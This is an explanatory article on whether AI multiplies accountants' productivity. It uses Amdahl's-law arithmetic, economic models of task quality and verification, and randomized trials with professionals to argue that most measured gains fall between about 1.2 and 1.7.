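# Can AI let one accountant do the work of many? Productivity multipliers in accounting and similar knowledge work

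## The claim that one accountant can do the work of many

Accountants record, check and explain the finances of businesses, governments and households. Accounting has long ranked high on lists of jobs that computers might take over, because much of the work follows written rules and repeats every month or every year. Now that AI models can read documents and operate software, some people make the more specific claim that one accountant working with AI can produce what several produced before. John Gallemore, a professor at the University of North Carolina's business school, gave a typical version in May 2026. In UNC Kenan-Flagler's *AI and the accounting profession*, he suggested that a company that once needed "10 or 20 junior accountants" might now need two to oversee the process.

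The ratio is maybe five or ten to one. The two accountants who remain would also have a different job from the people they replace, overseeing the work instead of doing it. Gallemore expects them to need critical thinking and enough knowledge of the company to judge when to trust the output. The remark accompanied a study of corporate job postings from 2014 to 2023, before most companies had generative AI, so it is a forecast, not a finding of the study.

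People who sell accounting software or invest in it make claims at least as large. Rillet, a startup whose AI agents run corporate ledgers, raised $100 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $1 billion. Seth Pierrepont of Iconiq, the investment firm that led the round, said that multibillion-dollar businesses were using Rillet with finance teams "a tenth the traditional size" (Lichtenberg, *Accounting AI startup Rillet reaches unicorn status with $1 billion valuation*, 2026). Iconiq gains if other companies believe this, and Pierrepont joined Rillet's board as part of the deal.

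When the bookkeeping company Pilot began selling its AI system, Meridian, to other accounting firms, its founder and chief executive, Jessica McKellar, claimed to manage a client portfolio with $500,000 in revenue "on the side after my kids go to bed", according to Accounting Today's *Pilot touts Meridian, says AI comparable to seasoned accountant*. The quote doesn't include the number of clients or hours needed to calculate a ratio. CountingWorks PRO, a vendor to small practices, advertises that a solo practitioner can operate like a five-person firm and that three people can deliver the output of ten, which imply multipliers of 5 and about 3.3.

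Janet Truncale, who runs EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, makes the smaller claim that she likes to think EY can "double in size with the workforce we have today" (Going Concern, *Janet Truncale Declares EY Won’t Shrink Their Workforce*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, went further in February 2026, predicting that AI would fully automate most computer-based office tasks, including accounting, within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft operates Copilot, one of the most widely used AI tools for office work, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*.

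### What accountants do

Accountants and auditors examine and interpret accounting records to prepare financial statements, give advice, or audit statements that other people prepared, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and auditors*. Clerks with less training keep the records. The United States had about 1.6 million bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in 2024, with median pay of $49,210, compared with $81,680 for accountants and auditors, according to the bureau's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*.

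How accountants can use saved hours depends on where they work. A company's finance department keeps one set of books, so it can only shrink or turn to other work. Gallemore and Pierrepont had this setting in mind. A public accounting firm serves many clients for fees, so it can use the hours to take on more clients, as McKellar and Truncale hope.

Bookkeeping is the most repetitive accounting work. A bookkeeper records every payment and receipt, assigns each to an account such as rent or wages, and then does the month-end close, the monthly routine of recording, reconciling and correcting a company's accounts before reporting them. Accounting Today's *What AI will do for you in 2026* collected forecasts from more than two dozen firm leaders and vendors. Jeff Seibert, founder of the accounting software company Digits, expected the close to need "dramatically less human involvement" by the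 end of 2026, and many of the others also put the close, or parts of it, at the top of their lists.

How much tax work is routine depends on the client. A wage earner's return can be prepared from a handful of forms, and Jim Bourke of the accounting firm Withum thought it the obvious candidate for automation. Randy Johnston of the consultancy K2 Enterprises thinks returns with missing data, novel transactions or unclear rules still need a person.

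An audit is an independent examination of a company's financial statements. Its repetitive part is testing, in which auditors sample hundreds or thousands of items and, for each sale, compare the order, shipping record and invoice. Auditors also use judgment to decide where a misstatement is most likely, whether management's estimates are reasonable, and how large an error must be to mislead a reader (materiality). Advising clients combines preparation that software can speed up with conversation, such as one in which a restaurant owner decides whether to open a second site.

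Murray wrote in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (2025) that in mid-2025 accountants used generative AI mainly for bookkeeping and little for audit, tax strategy or valuation. Since then, its use in audit has grown. In April 2026 EY (2026) announced that it was building AI agents into every phase of its audits worldwide, and it expects AI to support all audit activities by 2028.

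### One client's month

A restaurant might pay a small accounting firm to keep its books. Throughout the month, the restaurant's bank sends the firm's accounting software a feed, an automatic list of every card receipt, transfer and check. A bookkeeper or staff accountant, the preparer, codes each line, recording payments to the fish supplier as food costs and the transfer to the landlord as rent. The preparer also enters what the feed doesn't show, such as unpaid bills, one-twelfth of the annual insurance premium, and the month's wear on the ovens.

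The next step is reconciliation, which means comparing two records of the same money and explaining the differences. Suppose the ledger shows $48,200 in the checking account on the last day of the month and the bank statement shows $50,900. The preparer traces the $2,700 difference to a $3,000 check that the fish supplier has not cashed and a $300 bank fee that nobody recorded. The preparer records the fee in the ledger but leaves the check alone, because the bank will deduct it when the supplier cashes it. After these two adjustments, both records come to $47,900. Most differences are routine like these, but a rare one is a duplicate payment or a theft.

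The preparer then produces a profit-and-loss statement and a balance sheet and hands them to a qualified reviewer, usually a more senior accountant, who checks the work before anyone relies on it. The reviewer might ask why food costs rose by a fifth while sales stayed flat, and send the file back. When the answers satisfy the reviewer, a state-licensed certified public accountant (CPA) signs the report. With this sign-off, a named professional or firm takes responsibility for the work. In a small practice, the reviewer and the signer are often the same person.

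Companies that sell AI accounting have mostly automated the preparer's work. Numica, a New York startup, buys small practices from retiring owners and moves their work onto its own software. The software codes each transaction, builds the statements and prepares the tax filings (Gioino, *Meet the AI company retiring your CPA*, 2026). Accountants check the output, handle unusual cases and talk to clients, and a CPA still reviews and signs. Numica's chief executive, Slava Orekoff, says the software covered about 75% of the firms' workflows in its first year.

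Pilot's wording changed during 2026. In February, Pilot (2026) announced an "AI Accountant" that would run everything from onboarding to monthly close "with zero human intervention", and pitched it largely to business owners. In June, Pilot (2026) described Meridian, its product for accounting firms, as a system that closes the books and returns "review-ready" statements. The firm's accountants then check the statements, a step the firm has reason to want if it puts its name to the accounts.

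### The staffing pyramid

Large firms arrange these roles in a pyramid. Many juniors prepare the work, fewer managers review it, and a few partners, who own the firm, sign it and bring in clients. Juniors start with tasks such as counting cash and checking calculations, according to Vault. Firms hire them in large cohorts for routine work and expect most to leave, while a small fraction become partners, according to Tarki and Raczynski's *AI Is Upending How Consulting Firms Hire Talent* (2026). The arrangement is profitable because the firm bills a junior's hours for more than the junior earns. It also trains juniors, who learned by repetition until they could move into advisory roles, according to Thomson Reuters, which sells software to the profession.

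Gallemore's remark concerns only junior staff, and the gain for a whole team is smaller. Suppose a team has one partner, two managers and ten juniors. If two juniors with AI can do the work of ten, the team shrinks from 13 people to 5, and output per person is 2.6 times what it was, compared with five times for the juniors alone. That assumes the managers spend no longer on review than before. If the firm needs a third manager to check the software's output, the figure falls to about 2.2.

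Some firms have begun to hire fewer juniors. PwC's US chief executive said in August 2026 that the firm was hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants (Stan, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*, 2026), and the head of its UK firm described cuts to graduate hiring in 2025 (The Irish Times, 2025). Lower junior hiring fits the claim that AI now does juniors' work, but weak demand for a firm's services would also reduce hiring.

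### What a multiplier measures

A multiplier is a worker's output with AI divided by the same worker's output without it, at equal hours and quality. If a bookkeeper closes the books of 20 restaurants in a 160-hour month without AI, and 30 with AI in the same hours and with no more errors, the multiplier is 1.5. If the bookkeeper stayed late to reach 30, part of the gain comes from overtime. If the extra ten sets of books contain more mistakes, somebody will spend hours correcting them later. The comparison has to use the same worker because the accountants who take up AI first may already have been faster.

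Few people measure the multiplier itself. Researchers report an uplift, which is the gain from AI that a particular study measured, in whatever unit it used. Companies report whatever figure they have. People often use four such figures in place of the multiplier.

The largest claimed speedups are for single tasks. In Oliver's *The Solo Firm Isn't New. Its Ability to Scale Is*, Sam Leon, who runs a one-person firm in Richmond, Virginia, says AI builds in 5 minutes the tax workpapers that used to take a person 3 to 5 hours, which is 36 to 60 times faster. But workpapers are one part of the job, and Leon still reviews them. Nicolas Kopp, Rillet's chief executive, says some tasks fell from a full day to a couple of minutes, a factor of more than 200, while his investor claims a factor of ten for the whole finance team.

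Turnaround time is the calendar time from start to delivery. McKellar's promise that new clients can have their books closed "in hours, not weeks" is about turnaround. Much of those weeks may be spent waiting for a bank statement or for the owner to answer an email. Software that shortens the wait pleases the client but may not save the accountant any working time.

Clients per accountant is a closer measure of one accountant's output, and a natural one for a public accounting firm. But it also rises when a firm takes on smaller clients, sends work to contractors abroad, or stops calling clients every month.

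Revenue per employee is the loosest of the four measures. Rillet's best-known example is Mercor, an AI company whose three-person finance team, according to Rillet, manages a business heading past $2 billion in annual recurring revenue. But finance work grows with the number and variety of transactions, and a company with a few large customers sends few invoices. The comparison may also be with a hypothetical department, since a company that has grown very fast may never have employed the thirty people a traditional team would imply.

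Profit margins give a lower estimate of the multiplier. Numica says that margins at its first practice rose from 37% to 52% within two months, which would mean costs fell from 63 cents to 48 cents per dollar of revenue. If all of those costs were wages and prices did not change, each dollar of wages brought in about 1.3 times as much revenue as before. Numica's target of a 70% margin would raise that ratio to 2.1. Some of the gain may not come from AI, because Gioino also reports that Numica takes over billing, hiring and technical systems from the first day.

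### Assistants and agents

How large the multiplier could be depends on the kind of AI. An AI assistant answers a question or drafts a document, and the accountant does the rest. An AI agent uses software tools itself to carry out a task with many steps. David Yue, whose company Accordance sells agents to tax and accounting firms, makes the same distinction in the Journal of Accountancy advertising supplement *What AI agents mean for CPA firms*. He says most tools are "sophisticated question-answerers", whereas an agent runs the tax return or reconciles the accounts.

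In the restaurant's reconciliation, an accountant with an assistant would paste in the unmatched items, read the suggestion that $300 looks like a bank fee, check it, and post the entry by hand. An agent would open the ledger and the bank statement, match the lines, post the fee, and leave a list of unexplained items. Such agents can be set up without a large vendor. Wesley Hartman, founder of the consultancy Automata Practice Development, connected Anthropic's model Claude to the bookkeeping program Xero, uploaded some bills, and told it to enter them and add the vendors, which it did without trouble.

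An assistant takes up a person's time at every step, so the overall gain is limited by how much it helps with each one. With an agent, the person could in principle only give instructions and review the result, so claims that one accountant can do the work of five or ten presuppose agents. Investors have backed that possibility with $100 million for Basis, which sells agents that prepare financial statements and file tax returns, at a valuation of $1.15 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-for-Accounting Startup Basis Hits $1.15 Billion Valuation* (2026). But OpenAI, whose models Basis uses, reports that firms working with those agents save an average of 30% of their time. A job that took ten hours then takes seven, which is a multiplier of about 1.4 at most.

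## How a time saving becomes a multiplier

The 30% saving that OpenAI reports converts directly into a multiplier because it is a share of all hours worked. The gain from speeding up a single task also depends on how much of the week that task used to take. If tax workpapers used to take a quarter of solo practitioner Sam Leon's hours, even a 60-fold speedup on them would raise Leon's total output by only about a third.

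In general, let p be the share of working hours that AI speeds up, and k the factor by which it speeds them up. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) for the part AI doesn't touch, plus p/k for the part it does. So:

multiplier = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows, p/k shrinks toward zero, and the multiplier approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p). Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used similar reasoning in 1967 to show that adding processors helps little when part of a program has to run in sequence.

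### A 40-hour week

Suppose a staff accountant works 40 hours a week, with 16 spent on data entry and reconciliation and 24 on client calls, missing documents, unusual transactions and reports. If AI does the data entry and reconciliation ten times faster, those 16 hours become 1.6, the week's work takes 25.6 hours, and the multiplier is 40/25.6, or 1.56. If AI does them instantly, the week's work takes 24 hours and the multiplier is 1.67.

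Somebody also has to check the software's work. Adding 4 hours of new review to the tenfold case brings the week to 29.6 hours and the multiplier down to 1.35. Replacing the tenfold software with instant software would save only another 1.6 hours, less than the review adds. If review took 14.4 hours, it would cancel the gain.

The same formula gives these multipliers for other weeks, before any review:

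| Share of hours that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant (the ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

A multiplier of ten requires cutting 90% of the hours. In the 40-hour week, that leaves a total of 4 hours for client calls, unusual transactions and review. If the software is only ten times faster than a person, it has to speed up every hour of the week, including the calls. A multiplier of five, the lower end of what Gallemore's remark about junior accountants implies, still requires cutting 32 of the 40 hours.

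It is easy to overestimate p because it is a share of hours, while vendors tend to count tasks or transactions. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, points out that a high success rate on routine cases doesn't show how much of the labor is in the exceptions. Suppose a bookkeeper handles 1,000 bank lines a month. 950 of them take 20 seconds each, a little over five hours, and the other 50 take six minutes each, or five hours. Software that clears the 950 automates 95% of the lines but only about half of the time, so the ceiling on the multiplier is about 2, not the 20 that the line count would suggest. Likewise, Numica's figure of 75% of workflows would allow a multiplier of 4 only if those workflows also took 75% of the hours.

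The formula also assumes that the accountant fills the freed time with more of the same mix of work, which for a public accounting firm means more clients. And it assumes that the AI's work is as good as the accountant's.

### When one step spoils the rest

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) sets out a standard economic model of work in which quality at each step matters. It is named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product requires several tasks, and a worker's skill is the average share of the product's value that survives when that worker does a task. Kremer multiplies these shares together to get the value of the finished product. If a month-end close has ten steps and people do each at 99%, about 90% of the value survives. If software takes over one step and does it at 80%, the figure falls to about 73%, however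 fast the software is.

Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. Reliability at one step is then worth more when the other steps are reliable, so a careful firm loses more from an unreliable tool than a careless firm does. In a version of the model where work passes through stages, the most skilled people do the last stages, because a mistake there ruins more finished work. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he did the face and hands. Accounting firms already work this way, with juniors preparing the work and partners signing it, and the model suggests that they would keep their best people at the end even if software did everything before it.

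*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* applies similar reasoning to whole economies, where a problem at any point in a production chain can reduce output. In a month-end close, the weak link might be a business owner who doesn't send receipts.

Many bookkeeping errors can be corrected later without harm. If software codes a $40 lunch to the wrong account, the bookkeeper can fix it next month. A missed filing deadline or a wrong revenue figure in a loan application, by contrast, can cost the client many times the accountant's fee. The O-ring model probably describes a minority of accounting steps, but a firm can't always tell in advance which ones.

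### Where the freed hours go

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds machines to this kind of model. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks, and machines can do some of the tasks at a given quality. The worker then spends the freed hours on the remaining tasks and does them better, which the paper calls the "focus" mechanism.

In theory, the effect can be very large. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas works through the model assuming that each task's quality is proportional to the hours spent on it. Suppose a 40-hour week consists of five 8-hour tasks, and AI takes over two of them. The other three then get 13.3 hours each, so each becomes 1.67 times as good. Because the qualities multiply, the value of the whole rises to 4.6 times its old level if the AI matches the accountant's old quality on its two tasks. If the AI were only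 half as good on both, the value would still rise by about 16%.

An accounting office shouldn't expect 4.6, because a reconciliation that is correct after 8 hours isn't more correct after 13. The assumption fits advice, audit judgment or a dispute with a tax authority better, since more attention can keep improving these. The gain also comes as better work for the same clients, so it doesn't count toward a multiplier measured at equal quality. An accountant can spend a freed hour on another client or on better work for an existing one, but not both.

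Gans and Goldfarb conclude that measures of a job's exposure to AI, which add up its tasks one by one, overstate how many workers AI will displace when the tasks depend on each other. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together, because automating one changes the return on automating the next. Gans's 2026 essay *The Last Ten Per Cent* responds to a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In the formula's terms, that is a multiplier of ten. Gans replies that there might also be less work to do and fewer people needed to do it. He expects judgment to remain a bottleneck in professional services and displacement to be more direct in clerical work.

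Imas also sees a risk for narrow jobs, because a company that automates the last task in a job saves a salary, while automating one task out of twenty leaves the worker in place. By that logic, a clerk who only codes and matches transactions is in a weaker position than a CPA with a dozen duties, even if AI can do the same share of both jobs today.

### Checking as the scarce input

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the whole economy around the hours people need to check AI's work. For every task, it compares the cost of having AI do the task, which falls as computing power and data grow, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time. AI's work adds to useful output only where AI is cheaper than a worker and a person can afford to verify the result. One person can judge the output of one AI agent, but a hundred agents running at once soon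 produce more than that person has time to read.

Suppose each restaurant's monthly books take 6 hours to prepare and 2 to check, so an accountant can handle 20 restaurants in a 160-hour month. If AI prepared the books in no time, the accountant could check 80 sets, a multiplier of 4. After that, only faster checking could raise the multiplier, and halving the checking time would double it to 8.

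In the model, the cost of verifying a task is the expert's wage multiplied by the time an error takes to appear, divided by the expert's experience. This cost varies widely across accounting tasks. A bank reconciliation reveals many errors immediately because the two balances don't agree, while a tax position can look fine until an examiner challenges it years later. Applied to accounting, the model predicts that firms can safely hand reconciliations to AI, but will be tempted to use it on tax positions without checking them properly, because the work is cheap to produce and expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues also expect experienced checkers to become scarcer, since juniors gain their experience by doing the routine work that AI takes over.

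How much this limits the multiplier depends on whether checking also gets easier. Catalini and colleagues say better tools for inspecting AI's work could help, and they count any check that software can run as part of execution. Software can do a lot of accounting review, such as testing whether totals agree, whether a company paid a supplier twice, or whether food costs jumped. The remaining review, such as deciding whether the owner's explanation for the jump is believable, is the scarce part.

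### Handing over a run of steps

An accountant who checks every AI step separately gives up much of the gain. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a fixed sequence of steps. The worker can do a step by hand, have AI do it and check the result, or let AI run several steps in a row and check only the last. A longer run is more likely to fail, and the worker repeats it until it succeeds.

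Their example has three steps, which take 25, 6 and 8 units of time by hand:

- AI gets the first step right 95% of the time, but prompting and checking it takes 25 units, as long as doing it.
- AI gets the second step right only 30% of the time, and each attempt takes 3.5 units of the worker's time.
- AI gets the third step right 90% of the time, and each attempt takes 4 units.

If the worker decides separately for each step whether to use AI, only the third step is worth giving to it, and the job takes 35.4 units instead of 39, a multiplier of 1.1. If the same AI runs all three steps and the worker checks only the final result, the run succeeds about one time in four. The worker then has to prompt and check about four times, but each attempt takes only 4 units, so the job takes 15.6 units, a multiplier of 2.5.

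The order of the work matters too. In another example from Demirer and colleagues, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. The firm uses no AI if the two kinds alternate, but it gives AI both of the steps it does fairly well if they are next to each other. In a month-end close, coding, matching and drafting statements follow one another, so an agent could run them together. It would save much less time if the accountant had to call the client between steps.

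The model assumes that checking the last step reveals a failure anywhere in the run and takes the same time however long the run is. This assumption often fails in accounting. Financial statements still balance if the software books a new oven as a repair, so a reviewer who reads only the statements may never notice. Demirer and colleagues point out that the mechanism would still work if each added step required some extra checking time, as long as that was less than the time the step would otherwise take. That addresses the checking time, but not the errors that the reviewer never finds.

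They also tested the model's predictions on documented business processes and on the tasks of US occupations. AI carried out neighboring steps far more often than would happen by chance. This fits the model, but it shows where people use AI, not how much time they save.

### When the ceiling moves

The ceiling of 1/(1 − p) holds only while the list of tasks stays the same. A firm can raise p by changing the job, even if its software gets no faster. Suppose the 24 hours that AI didn't touch include 6 spent chasing clients for missing receipts and 3 on a monthly report that nobody opens. If an agent takes over all the chasing and the firm drops the report, 15 of those hours remain. With the 1.6 hours of accelerated work and 4 hours of review, the week's work takes 20.6 hours, and the multiplier rises from 1.35 to 1.94.

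Demirer and colleagues show that such changes can come in jumps. In one two-step example, the firm uses no AI while the AI's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 0.92 the firm gives the AI one step, and above that it gives the AI both steps as a single run. Between these thresholds, each improvement in the AI yields less than the one before. A firm's multiplier could therefore barely move through several releases of a product and then rise quickly when the firm reorganizes.

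A larger reorganization would change which tasks belong to each job. Whenever work passes from one person to another, someone has to explain what has been done, so giving one person all of a client's work saves time. But that person must have every skill the work requires, and the firm pays for those skills even when the work is easy. Demirer and colleagues leave open whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower. An accounting firm might merge the preparer's and manager's jobs, or it might hire lower-paid staff to do only the checking.

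### Cheaper work and the demand for it

A high multiplier does not necessarily mean fewer accountants. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker learns to make ten a day and customers still want only ten a day in total, the firm keeps one worker. If a lower price leads customers to buy more than a hundred a day, the firm hires more workers.

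Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If a firm passes all of its savings on to clients, the number of workers it needs changes by a factor of m^(e − 1), where m is the multiplier and e is the elasticity. With a multiplier of 1.35 and an elasticity of 0.5, the firm needs about 14% fewer accountants. With an elasticity of 1.5, it needs about 16% more. Accounting probably has work of both kinds. A listed company buys one audit of its annual accounts however cheap audits become, while a restaurant that sees its accountant only at tax time might start buying monthly bookkeeping if the price halved. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and employment, likewise concludes that the effect depends partly on how far productivity gains raise demand.

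The spreadsheet is the usual precedent. VisiCalc, the first modern spreadsheet program, went on sale in October 1979 and cut 20 hours of manual calculation to 15 minutes, according to Public Accountant, a trade magazine. That is an 80-fold speedup on one task. Allen Sneider, an accountant and VisiCalc's first registered owner, recalled in a radio report carried by WFAE (2015) that clients responded by asking for more, such as what would happen if they hired more people or changed their prices. Planet Money, which produced that report, counted 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and 600,000 more accountants in the United States than in 1980, according to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*. The American economy also grew a great deal over those decades, so the spreadsheet can't explain all of the new jobs.

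Autor and Thompson (2026) report in *Beyond Job Displacement* that between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks' employment fell by 32% while their wages rose by 39%. Software had taken over the filing and basic arithmetic and left the complex reconciliations, which fewer people could do. For inventory clerks, computers took over the skilled part of the job, so wages fell by 13% and employment rose by 175%. AI agents now do reconciliations too, so the next round of automation could affect accounting clerks more like it affected inventory clerks.

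Later accounting software doesn't seem to have repeated the spreadsheet's effect on accountants. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter compared software investment with students' choices and entry-level pay between 2009 and 2019. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* reports that as investment rose, the number of accounting majors grew far more slowly and their wages lagged behind those of finance majors. The researchers think this happened because employers preferred buying software to raising entry-level accountants' pay, and students noticed.

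## Experiments that gave AI to some professionals and not to others

The speedups in the examples so far were invented. Researchers can measure real ones with a randomized trial, in which they give AI to randomly chosen workers and compare the time and quality of their work with everyone else's. Because the choice is random, the AI group shouldn't be faster or more motivated to begin with, so a clear difference afterwards is the effect of the AI. Firms' records rarely allow this comparison, because the accountants who use AI usually chose to.

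A time saving of 40% in a trial gives a multiplier of 1/(1 − 0.4), or 1.67, by the same calculation as for OpenAI's 30%. Papers often call this "40% faster", which sounds more like a multiplier of 1.4. Better quality doesn't raise the multiplier, but worse quality lowers it.

### The 2023 trials

In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang had 453 college-educated professionals write press releases, short reports, analysis plans and delicate emails, tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each. Some of them could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. According to a summary by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, this group took about 40% less time and earned grades about 18% higher, so the multiplier on this kind of writing was 1.67. Most ChatGPT users handed in its text unchanged or nearly so, after three minutes of editing on average. The time saved came mostly from not writing the text themselves,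 which is fine for a press release but much riskier for a letter to a tax authority.

The same year, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and co-authors ran a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), using the stronger GPT-4. Each consultant did one of two assignments modeled on real projects. The first was to develop a new product and plan its marketing. On that assignment, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, took 25.1% less time, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better, according to Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* The time saving alone gives a multiplier of 1.34. Counting the extra tasks would bring it to about 1.5.

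The second assignment asked for a yes-or-no business recommendation based on several kinds of data, and the researchers chose it because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner and wrote answers that graders rated higher, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Because accuracy fell, the time they saved can't be converted into a productivity multiplier at equal quality.

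Dell'Acqua and co-authors called the boundary between the two assignments a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it. Consultants who kept most of GPT-4's text did better on the first assignment and worse on the second. Those who coped with both either kept the judgment calls and delegated the rest, or questioned and rewrote the AI's output as they went. Many experienced consultants couldn't tell when the AI's output was misleading, even on work close to their daily jobs.

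### Law students with newer models

Much of the later evidence comes from law, where people apply written rules to a client's facts, as accountants do in tax research. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) had 60 law students draft a complaint, a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a client memo, with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 took 22% less time on average, a productivity multiplier of 1.28, and graders who didn't know who had used it found barely any difference in quality.

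In a larger, later trial in the autumn of 2024, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026, *AI-Powered Lawyering*) gave 127 upper-level law students six assignments to do without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI. o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, and Vincent AI is a legal research tool that finds sources and writes from them. Law professors graded accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism on a scale of 1 to 7, according to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*. OpenAI and Vincent's owner, vLex, gave the students free access but did not fund the study.

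Both tools saved time on five of the six assignments, 14–37% with Vincent and 12–28% with o1-preview, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). Those savings are equivalent to productivity multipliers of 1.16 to 1.59 for Vincent and 1.14 to 1.39 for o1-preview. Quality rose on four assignments, by 8–15% with Vincent and 10–28% with o1-preview, mostly in clarity and organization. Neither tool improved accuracy much, and the graders found 11 invented facts or citations in the work done with o1-preview and 3 in the work done with Vincent.

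Schwarcz and colleagues emphasize a larger figure, a productivity gain of 50% to 130% on five assignments, which would be a multiplier of up to 2.3. But that figure includes gains in quality as well as time savings. Even if o1-preview's largest quality gain and largest time saving had come on the same assignment, dividing average quality by average time would give a multiplier of 1.28/0.72, or about 1.8. The higher figures probably come from averaging each student's points per minute, which gives a lot of weight to a few very fast students. A memo that scores 6 isn't worth one and a half memos that score 4, so the time savings are a better guide to how many more clients a person could serve.

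In 2026 Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues reported a trial with about 100 students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes its four stages. A fictional partner emailed the students five sources on an obscure point of property law and asked for a summary of the rule within 75 minutes. One group used Gemini for this. Everyone then took a short comprehension test and wrote a memo applying the rule to new facts, both without AI. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the memo with Gemini.

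Students who used Gemini for the first stage finished it faster and did 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. They also wrote better memos in the later stage without AI, perhaps because they were working from a better summary. The final revision improved many weak memos but made some strong ones worse.

### Two central banks

Central-bank staff read financial documents and analyze data, so their work is closer to accounting. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) tested both activities at the Central Bank of Ireland. On the document task, people with AI took 34% less time, a multiplier of 1.52, and their answers scored 17% higher. On the data task, they were no faster and their answers scored 12% lower, so the multiplier was below 1. One trial can't settle which task accounting resembles more, but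 a month-end close involves a lot of data analysis.

In *A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI*, Marsal and Perkowski (2025) randomly assigned some employees of the National Bank of Slovakia to use AI on tasks ranging from routine to non-routine. Most participants worked better and more efficiently with it. The gains were larger on non-routine work, contrary to the common expectation that AI helps most with repetitive tasks. One likely reason is that ordinary software already handled much of the routine work, such as matching and adding up, leaving people to work with text.

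People in routine jobs gained more than their colleagues did, although AI helped least with the routine parts of their work. Marsal and Perkowski estimate from a simulation that once staff have AI, the bank could raise output by a further 7.3% by changing who does which tasks, with no improvement in the tool.

### Trials on accounting itself

Almost no comparable trials of accounting, tax or audit work exist yet. The registered study *Human + AI in Accounting* includes an experiment planned for about 300 accountants, and its researchers have so far reported a pilot. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose two experiments on auditors. They predict that auditors who hand work to AI will feel less motivated and then show worse judgment on their next task. If they are right, a trial that times only the AI-assisted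 task would miss the decline in judgment on the next one.

### The results on one scale

The table converts the time savings from these trials into productivity multipliers. It also includes a 2024 trial by Usdan and co-authors, in which graduate students wrote professional memos. With ChatGPT, their writing time fell by 64.5% and their average grade rose from B+ to A, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. Students writing in a second language gained the most, so accountants who already write fluently may gain less.

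| Trial | Work | AI tool | Time saved | Quality with AI | Multiplier on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | Short business writing | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 40% | 18% higher | 1.67 |
| Dell'Acqua and co-authors, BCG | Product development | GPT-4 | 25% | Over 40% higher | 1.34 |
| Dell'Acqua and co-authors, BCG | Business recommendation | GPT-4 | Some | 19 points fewer correct | None at equal quality |
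| Choi and colleagues | Legal drafting | GPT-4 | 22% | Little change | 1.28 |
| Usdan and co-authors | Professional memos | ChatGPT | 64.5% | B+ to A | 2.82 |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | Five legal assignments | Vincent AI | 14–37% | Up to 15% higher | 1.16–1.59 |
| Schwarcz and colleagues | Five legal assignments | o1-preview | 12–28% | Up to 28% higher | 1.14–1.39 |
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | Reading documents | Generative AI | 34% | 17% higher | 1.52 |
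| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | Analyzing data | Generative AI | None | 12% lower | Below 1 |

Most of the multipliers fall between about 1.2 and 1.7. The highest is below 3, on a task that consisted almost entirely of writing.

Another trial seems to show that one person with AI can do the work of two. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, describes how 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than people working alone without it, and matched the quality of pairs without AI, according to the research summaries at Empirical Economics of AI. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would lift an average person above about 64% of those working alone without AI. People working alone with AI also spent roughly 16% less time on the task, which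 by itself is a multiplier of only 1.19.

If a company assigns two people because one can't do the job well enough, one person with AI who matches the pair has a multiplier of 2, because the second person is free for other work. But a pair produces one proposal, and the second person may improve it only slightly, in which case the multiplier is smaller. In an accounting firm, the second person is often the reviewer, who is useful partly because they didn't prepare the work.

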